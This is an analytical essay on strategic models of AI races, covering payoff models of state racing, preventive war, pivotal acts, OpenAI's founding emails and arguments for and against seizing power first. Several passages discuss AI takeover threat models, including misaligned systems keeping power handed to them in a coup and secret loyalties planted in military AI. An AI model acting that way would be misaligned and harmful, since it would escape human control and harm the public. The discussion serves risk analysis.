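In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the US research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when two countries would race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though both would prefer not to. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic and military importance.

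Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that spends less on reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war. A country's average payoffs are:

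| | Rival chooses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

If its rival stays at baseline, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, it is an assurance game (called a coordination game in the paper).

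Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 40 and the slower country has a 20% chance of winning. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by 18, before counting the shared danger. If that danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 60 instead of the 70 they would get at baseline. If it lowers payoffs by 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 58, so both would rather stay at baseline together.

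The countries are still at risk even when they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, the preemption threshold is 1 − 18/c, where c is the harm from the danger. If c is 20, a country will accelerate if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its rival will. The threshold rises to 40% if c is 30, and to 80% if c is 90.

Mutual acceleration also remains a stable outcome however large the danger is. Once one country accelerates, both face the danger c anyway, so the other can improve its chance of winning by accelerating too, at no extra risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

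The paper also models a longer race, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and both countries earn something from their AI systems in the meantime. Suppose that the danger subtracts 10 from the payoff, so accelerating alone brings a net gain of 8 if AGI arrives. If there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive this round, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns about 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, careful development must earn 8 more per round. So two countries could cooperate for years and then start racing as AGI came closer, even if neither became more suspicious or hostile.

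Careful development may not earn more than racing, since companies make money by releasing better products sooner. A country may hold back if cheating would be punished with a permanent race. But nobody can punish a country that has already won, so this threat weakens as AGI approaches.

### Why a shared catastrophe might not slow the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026), David Tan argues that countries wouldn't delay launching AGI just because a mistake could destroy them both. His model is about deploying AI too early, not about seizing political power. Two countries are in the last stage of a race, and each must decide whether to launch its AGI now or let the other launch first.

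Suppose the prize is worth 20, launching reduces a country's payoff by 10, and there is an 80% chance that the system is safe. If it isn't, each country loses 100, whoever launched it. The country that launches second gets none of the prize.

- Launching first is worth −14 on average (80% of 20, minus 20% of 100, minus 10).
- Letting the rival launch first is worth −20 (20% of −100).

Launching first is better by 6, although it is a terrible bet. If the catastrophe costs 1,000 instead of 100, the two payoffs become −194 and −200, and the difference is still 6. In general, if V is the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, D each country's loss in a catastrophe, I the cost of launching and S the follower's share of the prize, the payoffs are:

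- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A country therefore prefers to lead whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large the catastrophe would be.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which launching first beats following but still has a negative expected value. In the example, the region covers prizes between 12.5 and 37.5. If D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. Tan also gives a minimum for D, but it doesn't follow from the equations, because if the follower gets nothing, the region exists whenever a catastrophe is possible. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", wouldn't stop the race, since it would only persuade countries that D is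 larger than they thought.

In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, the harm a war would do is a reason not to attack but not a reason to stop waiting, because there is no war as long as both sides hold back. The prospect of a more destructive war therefore deters attack more strongly.

Tan's result depends on comparing launching first only with launching second, and never with a world in which nobody launches. In the example, each country would get 0 if neither launched, which is much better than −14. Neither launching is better throughout the suicide region, because launching there is by definition worse than nothing happening. Two countries that could both hold back would be in an assurance game, and the prospect of catastrophe would give them a strong reason to hold back.

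Tan argues in defence that the race has already started, so a country must assume its rival is accelerating. That may be right, but it is still a belief about the rival. If each country launches only because it is sure the other will, the result is a self-fulfilling cycle, and the suicide region supports the first view more than the second. Moving first is worthwhile whatever the rival intends only if the prize is above the region, where launching has a positive expected value.

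### How liability or a shared prize would change the choice

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. The first is to penalize only the country that launches an unsafe system, so that the penalty doesn't cancel out when a country compares launching first with following. In the example, a penalty of 100 is enough to close the region, because launching first then beats following only when the prize is worth at least 37.5. Tan recommends a penalty of 2D, or 200, because an unsafe launch hurts both countries, and a planner who cared about both would wait until the prize was worth 62.5.

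Because nobody could collect a fine after a global catastrophe, Tan's scheme would have countries deposit the money in advance. They would lose it if they launched without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan accepts that no country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller deposits would still shrink the region.

The second way is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize, for example through a treaty that redistributes the profits. In the example, a share of 40% eliminates the region. For a prize of 20, about 19% is enough to make waiting better than launching first. Much of the pressure to launch first in the model therefore comes from the assumption that the loser gets nothing.

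The RAND model's result also depends on the loser's payoff. When the harm from the danger is set at 10, raising that payoff from 40 to 70 halves the gain from accelerating alone, from 18 to 9, and the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Cheap access to the winner's technology could raise the loser's payoff, as long as the winner can't or won't use its lead to dominate the loser.

### Does the argument apply to seizing power?

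In Tan's model, the catastrophe from launching a dangerous AI system doesn't affect either country's decision because it hurts both equally. A failed coup, by contrast, mostly hurts the plotters, while their rivals keep their jobs. Treason laws already work like Tan's penalty, so the prospect of failure should deter people within a country much more than it does in the model.

AI could weaken this deterrent. An executive who has built a secret loyalty into military systems can leave it dormant until success is almost certain, and risks little unless someone finds it. The penalty also deters little if the plotter's AI systems have replaced or overpowered the police and courts that would enforce it.

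The assumption that somebody will act is also harder to defend within a country. AI companies openly compete to build stronger systems, so each can reasonably expect the others to continue. But most presidents and executives aren't planning coups, so an official who assumed a rival was planning one would usually be wrong. The loser's share is also far from zero where defeated politicians keep their freedom and can run again, though a lasting AI-enabled dictatorship might take away those protections.

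The models fit states better, because a state that launched a controllable superintelligence first might gain a decisive strategic advantage from the launch alone. But the attempt could provoke an attack before it succeeded. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win the race, on this point. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China wouldn't start a preventive war before the United States finished, and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost.

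If China would attack rather than trust American promises, this commitment problem weakens the case for racing. The leading country can expect less from racing alone than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, so it has a reason to slow down or share what it builds.

### Is the AI race really a prisoner's dilemma?

A race is a prisoner's dilemma only if building superintelligence alone is better than nobody building it. Suppose winning safely is worth 1, nobody building is worth 0, and a catastrophe is K times as bad as winning is good. If d is the probability of catastrophe, building alone is worth (1 − d) − dK on average. This is negative when d is above 1/(1 + K), and both countries would then prefer that neither builds.

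If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the risk of catastrophe must be above 50% before mutual restraint becomes stable. If it is nine times as bad, a risk above 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, a risk above 1%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect these thresholds, but it does affect how easily fear could restart the race. The people who decide may also weigh catastrophe against winning differently from everyone else. For example, an ageing ruler who hopes that superintelligence will cure him might accept a risk that most citizens would find unacceptable.

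Edward Roussel and colleagues developed a fuller version of this reply in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They assume a state that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses has none. The table shows how bad losing control must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, for two equally capable states to hold back. The figures were calculated from the paper's formulas under three sets of assumptions.

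| | Mutual pause becomes stable | Pausing is better even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets 30% of the winner's payoff | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The loser gets nothing, but the winner is harder to predict | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. At ratios between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 they pause whatever the other does. Sharing the prize makes restraint easier, as in Tan's model. So does uncertainty about who would win, because cutting corners then gives a state less of an advantage.

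The paper also describes a situation called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both behave the same way. If losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader's best choice is to pause and the laggard's is to race. The laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to catch up, not because it fears the leader, so the leader's caution doesn't reassure it.

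*The Selfish Moratorium*, the same researchers' essay for general readers, describes loss of control as a harm that everyone shares. A missile mainly threatens the enemy, but an uncontrolled superintelligence also threatens the country that built it. Tan starts from the same fact and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Tan's basic model, somebody will launch, and the system is equally dangerous whoever does, so a country that waits doesn't make anyone safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so each state can reduce it by holding back.

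The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether, as a matter of fact, a race would continue at the same speed if one side stopped, and whether the remaining developer would be just as reckless without a competitor. If the race would slow or the remaining developer would be less reckless, one side's restraint reduces the danger, and the size of the catastrophe matters again.

But in this model, when two equal states both pause, each still has a 50% chance of building superintelligence safely. Pausing is therefore closer to very careful development than to a moratorium, so the figures can't show whether states would accept a ban on building it at all. *The Selfish Moratorium* also says that the argument is not a prediction that states will pause, and that current investment suggests the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

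A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. They would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. The pressure to compete increases when Root adds "wonder weapons" from AI breakthroughs, the possibility of preemptive strikes, or repeated rounds of play. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology.

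Root's result for repeated play shows that a long relationship can't be relied on to keep the peace. In the earlier RAND model, a long relationship can help if careful development brings enough benefit in the meantime. In both papers, though, states have a reason to cooperate once they believe the shared dangers outweigh the advantage of winning. Which game describes the AI race therefore depends on what leaders believe about the risk as well as on the technology.

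### How to tell greed and shifting power from fear

Learning that a rival doesn't plan to seize power should prevent a seizure that only fear would have caused, but it won't stop an executive who wants sole control. It also won't satisfy an executive who worries about how much power the president will have in five years, since she will want him to give up some of that power or put it under someone else's control.

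Better information about capabilities could even make things worse. If inspections find no hidden systems, rivals who feared them should become calmer. But generals with a reliable forecast of when machines will replace the army also know how long they have left to act. Fearon points out that preventive war happens partly because both sides agree about how power is shifting. Tan expects monitoring to keep countries calm as long as it shows that nobody is close to launching an AI system. Near the end of the race, once it shows that the leader is nearly ready, he thinks the laggard may rush out an unsafe system.

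The timing should also differ. Seizures driven by fear should follow alarms, such as unexplained troop movements or a leaked plan, and either side might move first. Seizures caused by a commitment problem should come shortly before a large, predictable shift in power, even if relations are good, and the side about to lose power should start them. Seizures driven by greed should come when success looks likely and the consequences of failure look mild, whether or not the rival has done anything alarming.

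Private records are better evidence of a plotter's motive than public justifications, since every usurper has a reason to claim self-defence. We would expect a frightened plotter to write privately about what the rival is about to do, and one with a preventive motive to write that the chance won't come again, perhaps while describing the rival as friendly.

Real cases will often mix these motives. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Fearon thinks this made them much more willing to risk a war. But he doubts that the preventive motive was enough by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Motives could mix in the same way with AI. If a rival finds ruling alone almost as attractive as sharing power, greed alone won't quite make it act, but its preemption threshold is so low that almost any alarm would.

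## The case that a well-meaning actor should take control first

Someone who fears a rival's power grab may come to see seizing power first as a duty. The argument is that advanced AI will give somebody overwhelming power whatever anyone does, so a careful actor should take it before a reckless or tyrannical one can. On this view, a careful actor who refused would avoid the wrong of seizing power but leave everyone else with a worse ruler.

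A milder version of this argument, about building AI rather than seizing power, is common among people who work on AI safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes a race to superintelligence, describes a camp whose members think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group should be the one to build it. The best-known proposals for a well-meaning actor to get ahead of everyone else come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, none of whom advocates a coup.

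### How far the proposals go

Yudkowsky, who has warned for about two decades that AI could kill everyone, uses the term "pivotal act" for a step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that would do so. His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is using an AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he wouldn't do this and offers it only as a rough guide to how powerful the AI would have to be.

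A group that carried out such an act would be destroying property in every country without permission, though it wouldn't be governing anyone. It could probably overpower any government that objected, so only its own restraint would keep it from going further than destroying chips.

Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies, led by the United States, to reach superintelligence well before China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the technology that helped the American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. He thinks a treaty is unlikely to work, because either side could secretly start a crash programme and a lead of a few months might become permanent. He also argues that a two-year lead would let the democracies stop for six months to make their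 systems safe, which they could not do with a lead of only two months.

Once the alliance was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. The alliance would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on who may build such systems. The Chinese government would stay in power, but it would have to trust a promise from rivals who could crush it, which is the commitment problem again. Aschenbrenner also expects countries to be strongly tempted to attack a rival's datacentres before the rival's lead becomes irreversible.

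In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, build quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the technology's benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries were better off giving up the contest. Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news outlet, found the military part of the proposal surprising but "almost convincing". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark replied that the strategy is against America's security interests. He thinks researchers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race would not gain control.

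Aschenbrenner and Amodei want lawful governments to gain power over other states. They don't want unelected people to take over a country. But a government could also use the same systems at home. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects that Amodei is strengthening the world's most lethal military under a president whom the magazine considers dangerous. The concern applies under any president, because people who trust a democracy enough to strengthen it can't choose who will lead it in five years. Amodei later wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether our political systems are mature enough to wield such power.

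### How fear of Google helped create OpenAI

The founders of OpenAI acted on a version of this argument in 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of their emails, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's blog.

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, a leading AI lab run by Demis Hassabis.

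OpenAI's founders said they wanted to spread power, and a draft of their announcement rejected AI "concentrated in the hands of the few". Yet Altman had suggested that a foundation should own the technology, and that when it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world, five people, including himself and Musk, should decide.

OpenAI and DeepMind competed for staff from the start. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff huge counteroffers "to try to kill it". OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk's message is good evidence of what he feared but weak evidence of what Hassabis intended.

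By 2017 OpenAI's founders were also afraid of one another. They thought they needed billions of dollars and were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise the money. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew.

Two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected in a letter that OpenAI (2024) later published. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it would be a bad idea to adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had said he didn't want to control AGI, but they worried that he would keep control once the company got close to building it. They also asked Altman why he wanted to be chief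 executive and how AGI related to his political goals.

Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023.

The emails show that fear of DeepMind's power helped create a competitor, OpenAI, and that the same fear then divided OpenAI's founders. Nobody in the emails was plotting to take over a country, and they don't show that DeepMind was planning a dictatorship or that AI would have developed more slowly without OpenAI.

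The two sides have since made much stronger claims about each other. In its commentary on the emails, written while Musk was suing it, OpenAI says that he demanded majority equity and absolute control. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days and once suggested passing that control to his children. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI.

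The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* quotes Musk's lawyer as saying that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity", and OpenAI's lawyer as saying that Musk "didn't get his way". The jury never decided who was right, because it found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

Altman also testified that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Euronews, 2026). If he is right, it isn't enough for the person who takes control to mean well.

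### Why planning a pivotal act can make the danger worse

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch responds to people who think the first team to build safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. He had met at least a dozen who seriously believed this. They argue that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first team let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe system.

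Critch largely accepts both premises but denies that the team must therefore attack its rivals. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI. It could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

He also argues that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm, in several ways:

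- Rivals find out, for example from staff who leave. They fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks.
- The project has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with them, and as the team grows its members start to distrust each other.
- Once the team has a powerful system, it feels pressure to use it before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves.

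A rival that learns of such a plan has good reason to think an attack is more likely, perhaps likely enough to make it act first. Perfect secrecy would prevent this, but if rivals know that AI developers tend to make such plans, they have reason to suspect even the developers who have none.

Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as when a dangerous AI has escaped onto the internet, but that AGI developers shouldn't be the ones planning it. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he suggests that many people and institutions could change the world's course together. This would take more coordination than a single drastic act but might involve less extreme risks.

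One commenter on the original post replied that supporters of pivotal acts disagree with Critch because they are much more pessimistic about convincing governments, not because they are making a logical mistake. The commenter added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Whether governments can be convinced seems to be the main disagreement. If governments will never act, Critch's alternative fails, but his warning about how rivals would react still applies.

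Another commenter questioned whether the first team would need to stop the others. A safe and powerful AI might protect people in other ways, such as by producing vaccines quickly, deterring attacks or helping rivals reach agreements. If so, letting other projects continue would be less dangerous than both Critch and his opponents assume.

### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions are less reassuring when several people have them and any one of them can act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery. Even if most of them think publishing would be a disaster, one who thinks it would do good can publish anyway. The decision tends to fall to whoever is most optimistic about acting, and that person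 is probably too optimistic.

Suppose five actors could each seize power, and a seizure would in fact do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one seizes power is 41%. It rises quickly as more people become able to act:

| Actors who could seize power | Chance that at least one wrongly does |
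|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

For five actors to be as safe as one, each would need to cut its chance of error from 10% to about 2%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to what the rest of the group thinks rather than acting on their own judgement alone.

In the example, requiring three of the five actors to agree would reduce the chance of a mistaken seizure from 41% to less than 1%. It would also rarely prevent a justified one. If each actor had a 90% chance of recognising that a seizure was justified, a majority would recognise it 99% of the time.

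The calculation assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same false intelligence report, they would make the same mistake, and a vote wouldn't help. One actor's mistake could also frighten the others into acting, so a single error could cause several attempts to seize power.

A person planning a coup also can't easily ask the other potential plotters for their opinion. But an executive who suspects the president can take the evidence to judges, legislators or colleagues. If none of them finds it convincing, the executive should wonder whether he is wrong.

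### Would rule by a human be better than rule by an AI?

Some people think the worst rival is a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The *AI-Enabled Coups* researchers discussed this view with LessWrong readers in 2025. They had written that working to prevent coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people were working on the problem.

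One reader drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen. Suppose a human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would lose all of it. If a human takeover also ended the race that makes an AI takeover likely, it would keep 90% of that value. Without a human takeover, the average outcome would be worse than that if the risk of an AI takeover were above 10%, and the reader thought most people who had studied the question put the risk higher.

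The reply was that a coup might do little to prevent an AI takeover. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader couldn't use many of them to supervise the AI systems carrying it out. The leader would have to trust the systems with enough power to overthrow a government, and a misaligned system could keep that power. If the systems handed it over, this would suggest that they were well aligned and that an AI takeover had been unlikely anyway.

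The case for a coup depends heavily on how much it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Suppose that risk is 30% without a coup, so waiting keeps 70% of the future's value on average. Suppose also that a successful coup would keep 90% of the value if no AI takeover followed. If the coup left the risk at 30%, it would keep only 63% on average (70% of 90%), which is worse than waiting. With these numbers, even a coup that is certain to succeed is better than waiting only if it reduces the risk to below about 22%.

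Other comments give reasons to doubt that the reduction would be that large. A coup in one country might not end the international race. An AI that took over a country for its human leader might also keep the leader as a figurehead until it no longer needed one. The leader would believe he was in charge, and it would be hard to say whether a human or an AI had taken over.

However, a country where an AI-enabled coup is possible might already have a big enough lead to end the international AI race. The coup's leader would probably be willing to use that lead, having already overthrown a government at home.

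The comparison may also understate the danger from human rulers. The post announcing the report suggested that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover. If so, there is no reason to stage a coup to prevent an AI takeover. The best ways to reduce the two dangers also overlap, since audits that search for secret loyalties could also find misaligned goals, and stronger security protects a model from both plotters and thieves. A well-meaning actor could work on audits and security without taking control.

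### What happens when every rival makes the argument

Imagine five leaders of governments and AI companies, none of whom wants to rule alone. Each hears the argument that somebody will seize power, so it had better be someone careful. If all five accept the argument, they make its first premise true, whereas nobody would seize power if they all rejected it.

Each of the five may also think they are the most careful, in which case at least four of them are wrong. A tyrant who sincerely believes in his own wisdom would be just as confident. Even the most careful of the five probably couldn't prove it to the others, who would see only another person preparing to take control.

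*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar criticism of the race between states. It argues that *Situational Awareness* presents the struggle for national dominance as a fact, and that telling people to see AI this way makes such a struggle more likely. Chinese leaders who read Aschenbrenner's chapter could reasonably conclude that the United States means to gain overwhelming power over China, and that China should gain such power first.

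*The Leopold Model*, a detailed response to Aschenbrenner, suggests that part of the disagreement may be about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. An actor who takes everyone else's choices as fixed will ask only whether its own seizure would improve matters, while one who expects its rivals to reason the same way has to ask what would happen if they all followed the same rule. The argument for taking control looks much weaker when the actor asks the second question, because the rule leads to five attempted seizures, of which only one can succeed.

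The argument could survive if outsiders could check that one actor was better than the others. Aschenbrenner offers a reason of this kind for favouring democracies, in addition to thinking their values are better. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he puts his faith in competition, experiment and the correction of mistakes. Outsiders can check whether a country has courts, elections and a free press much more easily than whether its leader is kind.

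The ability of democracies to correct their mistakes is a reason to help them stay ahead, not to seize power within one of them. Anyone who overthrew a democracy to protect it would remove that ability.

### What evidence would justify acting

The preemption threshold described earlier is based on what is best for the person who might seize power. A well-meaning actor should instead consider what is best for everyone. Suppose shared power is worth 100 to society, rule by the well-meaning actor is worth 60, and rule by the feared rival is worth 0. If the well-meaning actor is certain to succeed, seizing power is better for society when the rival would otherwise have more than a 40% chance of taking over.

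That is too favorable to the careful actor. If there is a 25% chance that he will become as bad as the rival, his rule is worth 45 on average, and the threshold rises to 55%. If half of all attempts also fail and lead to a civil war worth 10, an attempt is worth 27.5 on average, and the threshold is about 73%. An actor who thinks his own rule would be better than shared power has a threshold of zero, so his fear of a rival is only a pretext.

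It is hard to reach a 73% probability of a plot from suspicious behaviour alone. Suppose that one rival in a hundred is planning a seizure, and that 90% of plotters and 10% of innocent rivals become unusually secretive about their AI systems. Secrecy then raises the probability of a plot from 1% to only about 8%. A second sign, equally informative and independent of the first, would raise it to 45%, and a third to 88%.

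Because of the security dilemma, the careful actor's own preparations could make innocent rivals secretive too, and he could take their secrecy as proof of a plot. If half of innocent rivals became secretive, seeing a rival's secrecy would raise the probability that it was plotting from 1% to less than 2%.

A rival's bad character isn't enough to justify seizing power first either. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and points to its record, including mass surveillance and the detention of a million Uyghurs. That record is strong evidence that the party's rule over other countries would be terrible, but much weaker evidence that the party is about to try to conquer them. It may justify keeping a lead in AI, but a preemptive seizure would need evidence of a specific plan.

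The best evidence of a plot would be something an innocent but frightened rival would have little reason to do, such as writing orders to arrest legislators or building a secret loyalty into the army's drones. People with nothing to gain from a seizure of power should be able to check that evidence. If it convinced them, they could usually expose the plot, arrest the plotters or disconnect the drones without giving anyone sole control. Seizing power would be justified only if those remedies had already failed or couldn't work in time, and even then the actor should first give others a way to take the power back.

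## The case that fear restrains rivals instead of provoking them

Fear can also make people hold back. A president who suspects an AI company of planning a coup may be even more afraid of what would happen if he moved against it and failed. People who hold the fourth view think this second fear is usually stronger, or that good policy could make it stronger.

There are three separate arguments that fear restrains rivals. The first is that the losses from attacking a rival are too great. The second is that people who don't know who will end up in power have good reason to stop anyone from taking it. The third is that rivals can threaten to disable any AI project that seeks dominance. Some of these arguments are much stronger for rivalries between states, and others for rivalries within a country.

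### Why a frightened state might not attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the approach of AGI could tempt states to go to war. Their paper for RAND is about preventive attacks. They think four things determine how strong the temptation is:

- how large, fast and lasting the state expects the shift in power to be
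- how well an attack, or some other preventive measure, would work
- how much it would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with the rival is coming anyway, including extreme demands from the rival once it is stronger.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will use AGI to dominate it, which would be a loss of 100. Bombing the rival's datacentres has a 40% chance of preventing this, so it reduces the expected loss by 20 (50% of 40% of 100). But the bombing also has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, which would be a loss of 1,000, so it adds an expected loss of 50. The government therefore shouldn't attack, even though it is badly frightened.

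Even if the state were certain that its rival would dominate it, attacking would be worth only 40. It would attack if it also thought the bombing was 80% likely to work, or the chance of nuclear war was below 4%.

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Although the state without AGI has more to fear, a state that already has AGI knows that it works and might use it to make an attack more effective and retaliation weaker. Its relative power is also about to fall, like that of country A in Slantchev's example.

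If this is right, the cost of war restrains the state that is behind more than the state that is ahead. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which a coalition of democracies gets well ahead and then offers China a deal. The coalition would be most tempted to attack if China refused the deal and began to catch up.

### How leaders' beliefs change the odds

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a later version of the RAND paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). According to the quoted text, the danger of an attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and "decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect it to arrive quickly and give the first state to develop it a lasting lead. Leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they thought that they would otherwise be at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that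 they could attack without starting a general war. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states that are behind have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become is honest and useful but could also make leaders more willing to attack. He concludes that the chance of war probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world.

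That goes a little too far. In the example above, a leader who comes to believe in AGI will expect a larger loss from falling behind, but that doesn't make bombs more effective or nuclear war less destructive. If the expected loss doubled from 100 to 200, the benefit of attacking would be 40, still less than the harm of 50. This leader would attack only if the expected loss rose above 250. Some leaders may think the loss is that large, though, particularly if they expect the rival's rule to be permanent.

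In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung weigh the reasons for and against expecting a preventive war. One reason against is that a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme would be difficult to destroy. Another is that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and a government that doesn't believe in the threat won't go to war over it.

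They also give several reasons why war might happen anyway:

- In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. A state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.
- A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so an AI race could push a crisis over the island into war.
- AI systems are much harder to count than missiles. Both sides might expect to win a war, and one might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.
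- A state that wrongly thinks AI could find its submarines or stop its missiles may still be quick to fire in a crisis.

Disbelief restrains governments only as long as AI looks unimpressive, whereas the danger of nuclear retaliation restrains them until AI can remove it. Disbelief may already be fading. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they also note that his administration has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it believed the race would decide who rules the world. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, though they think it might start if it believed the United States was.

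Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, is more optimistic in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, so that no single moment gives one state the chance to dominate. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that Chinese experts, according to most reports, see a gradual contest. He accepts that leaders' perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that the outlook could change if leaders came to believe there was one decisive threshold.

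If Mazarr is right, governments have remained calm mainly because they aren't very frightened, so their calm doesn't show that fear restrains them. Similarly, *The Manhattan Trap* raises the possibility that China might decide not to attack American AI projects because it thinks it has a good chance of winning the race itself. China would then be restrained by confidence, which it could lose if it fell further behind.

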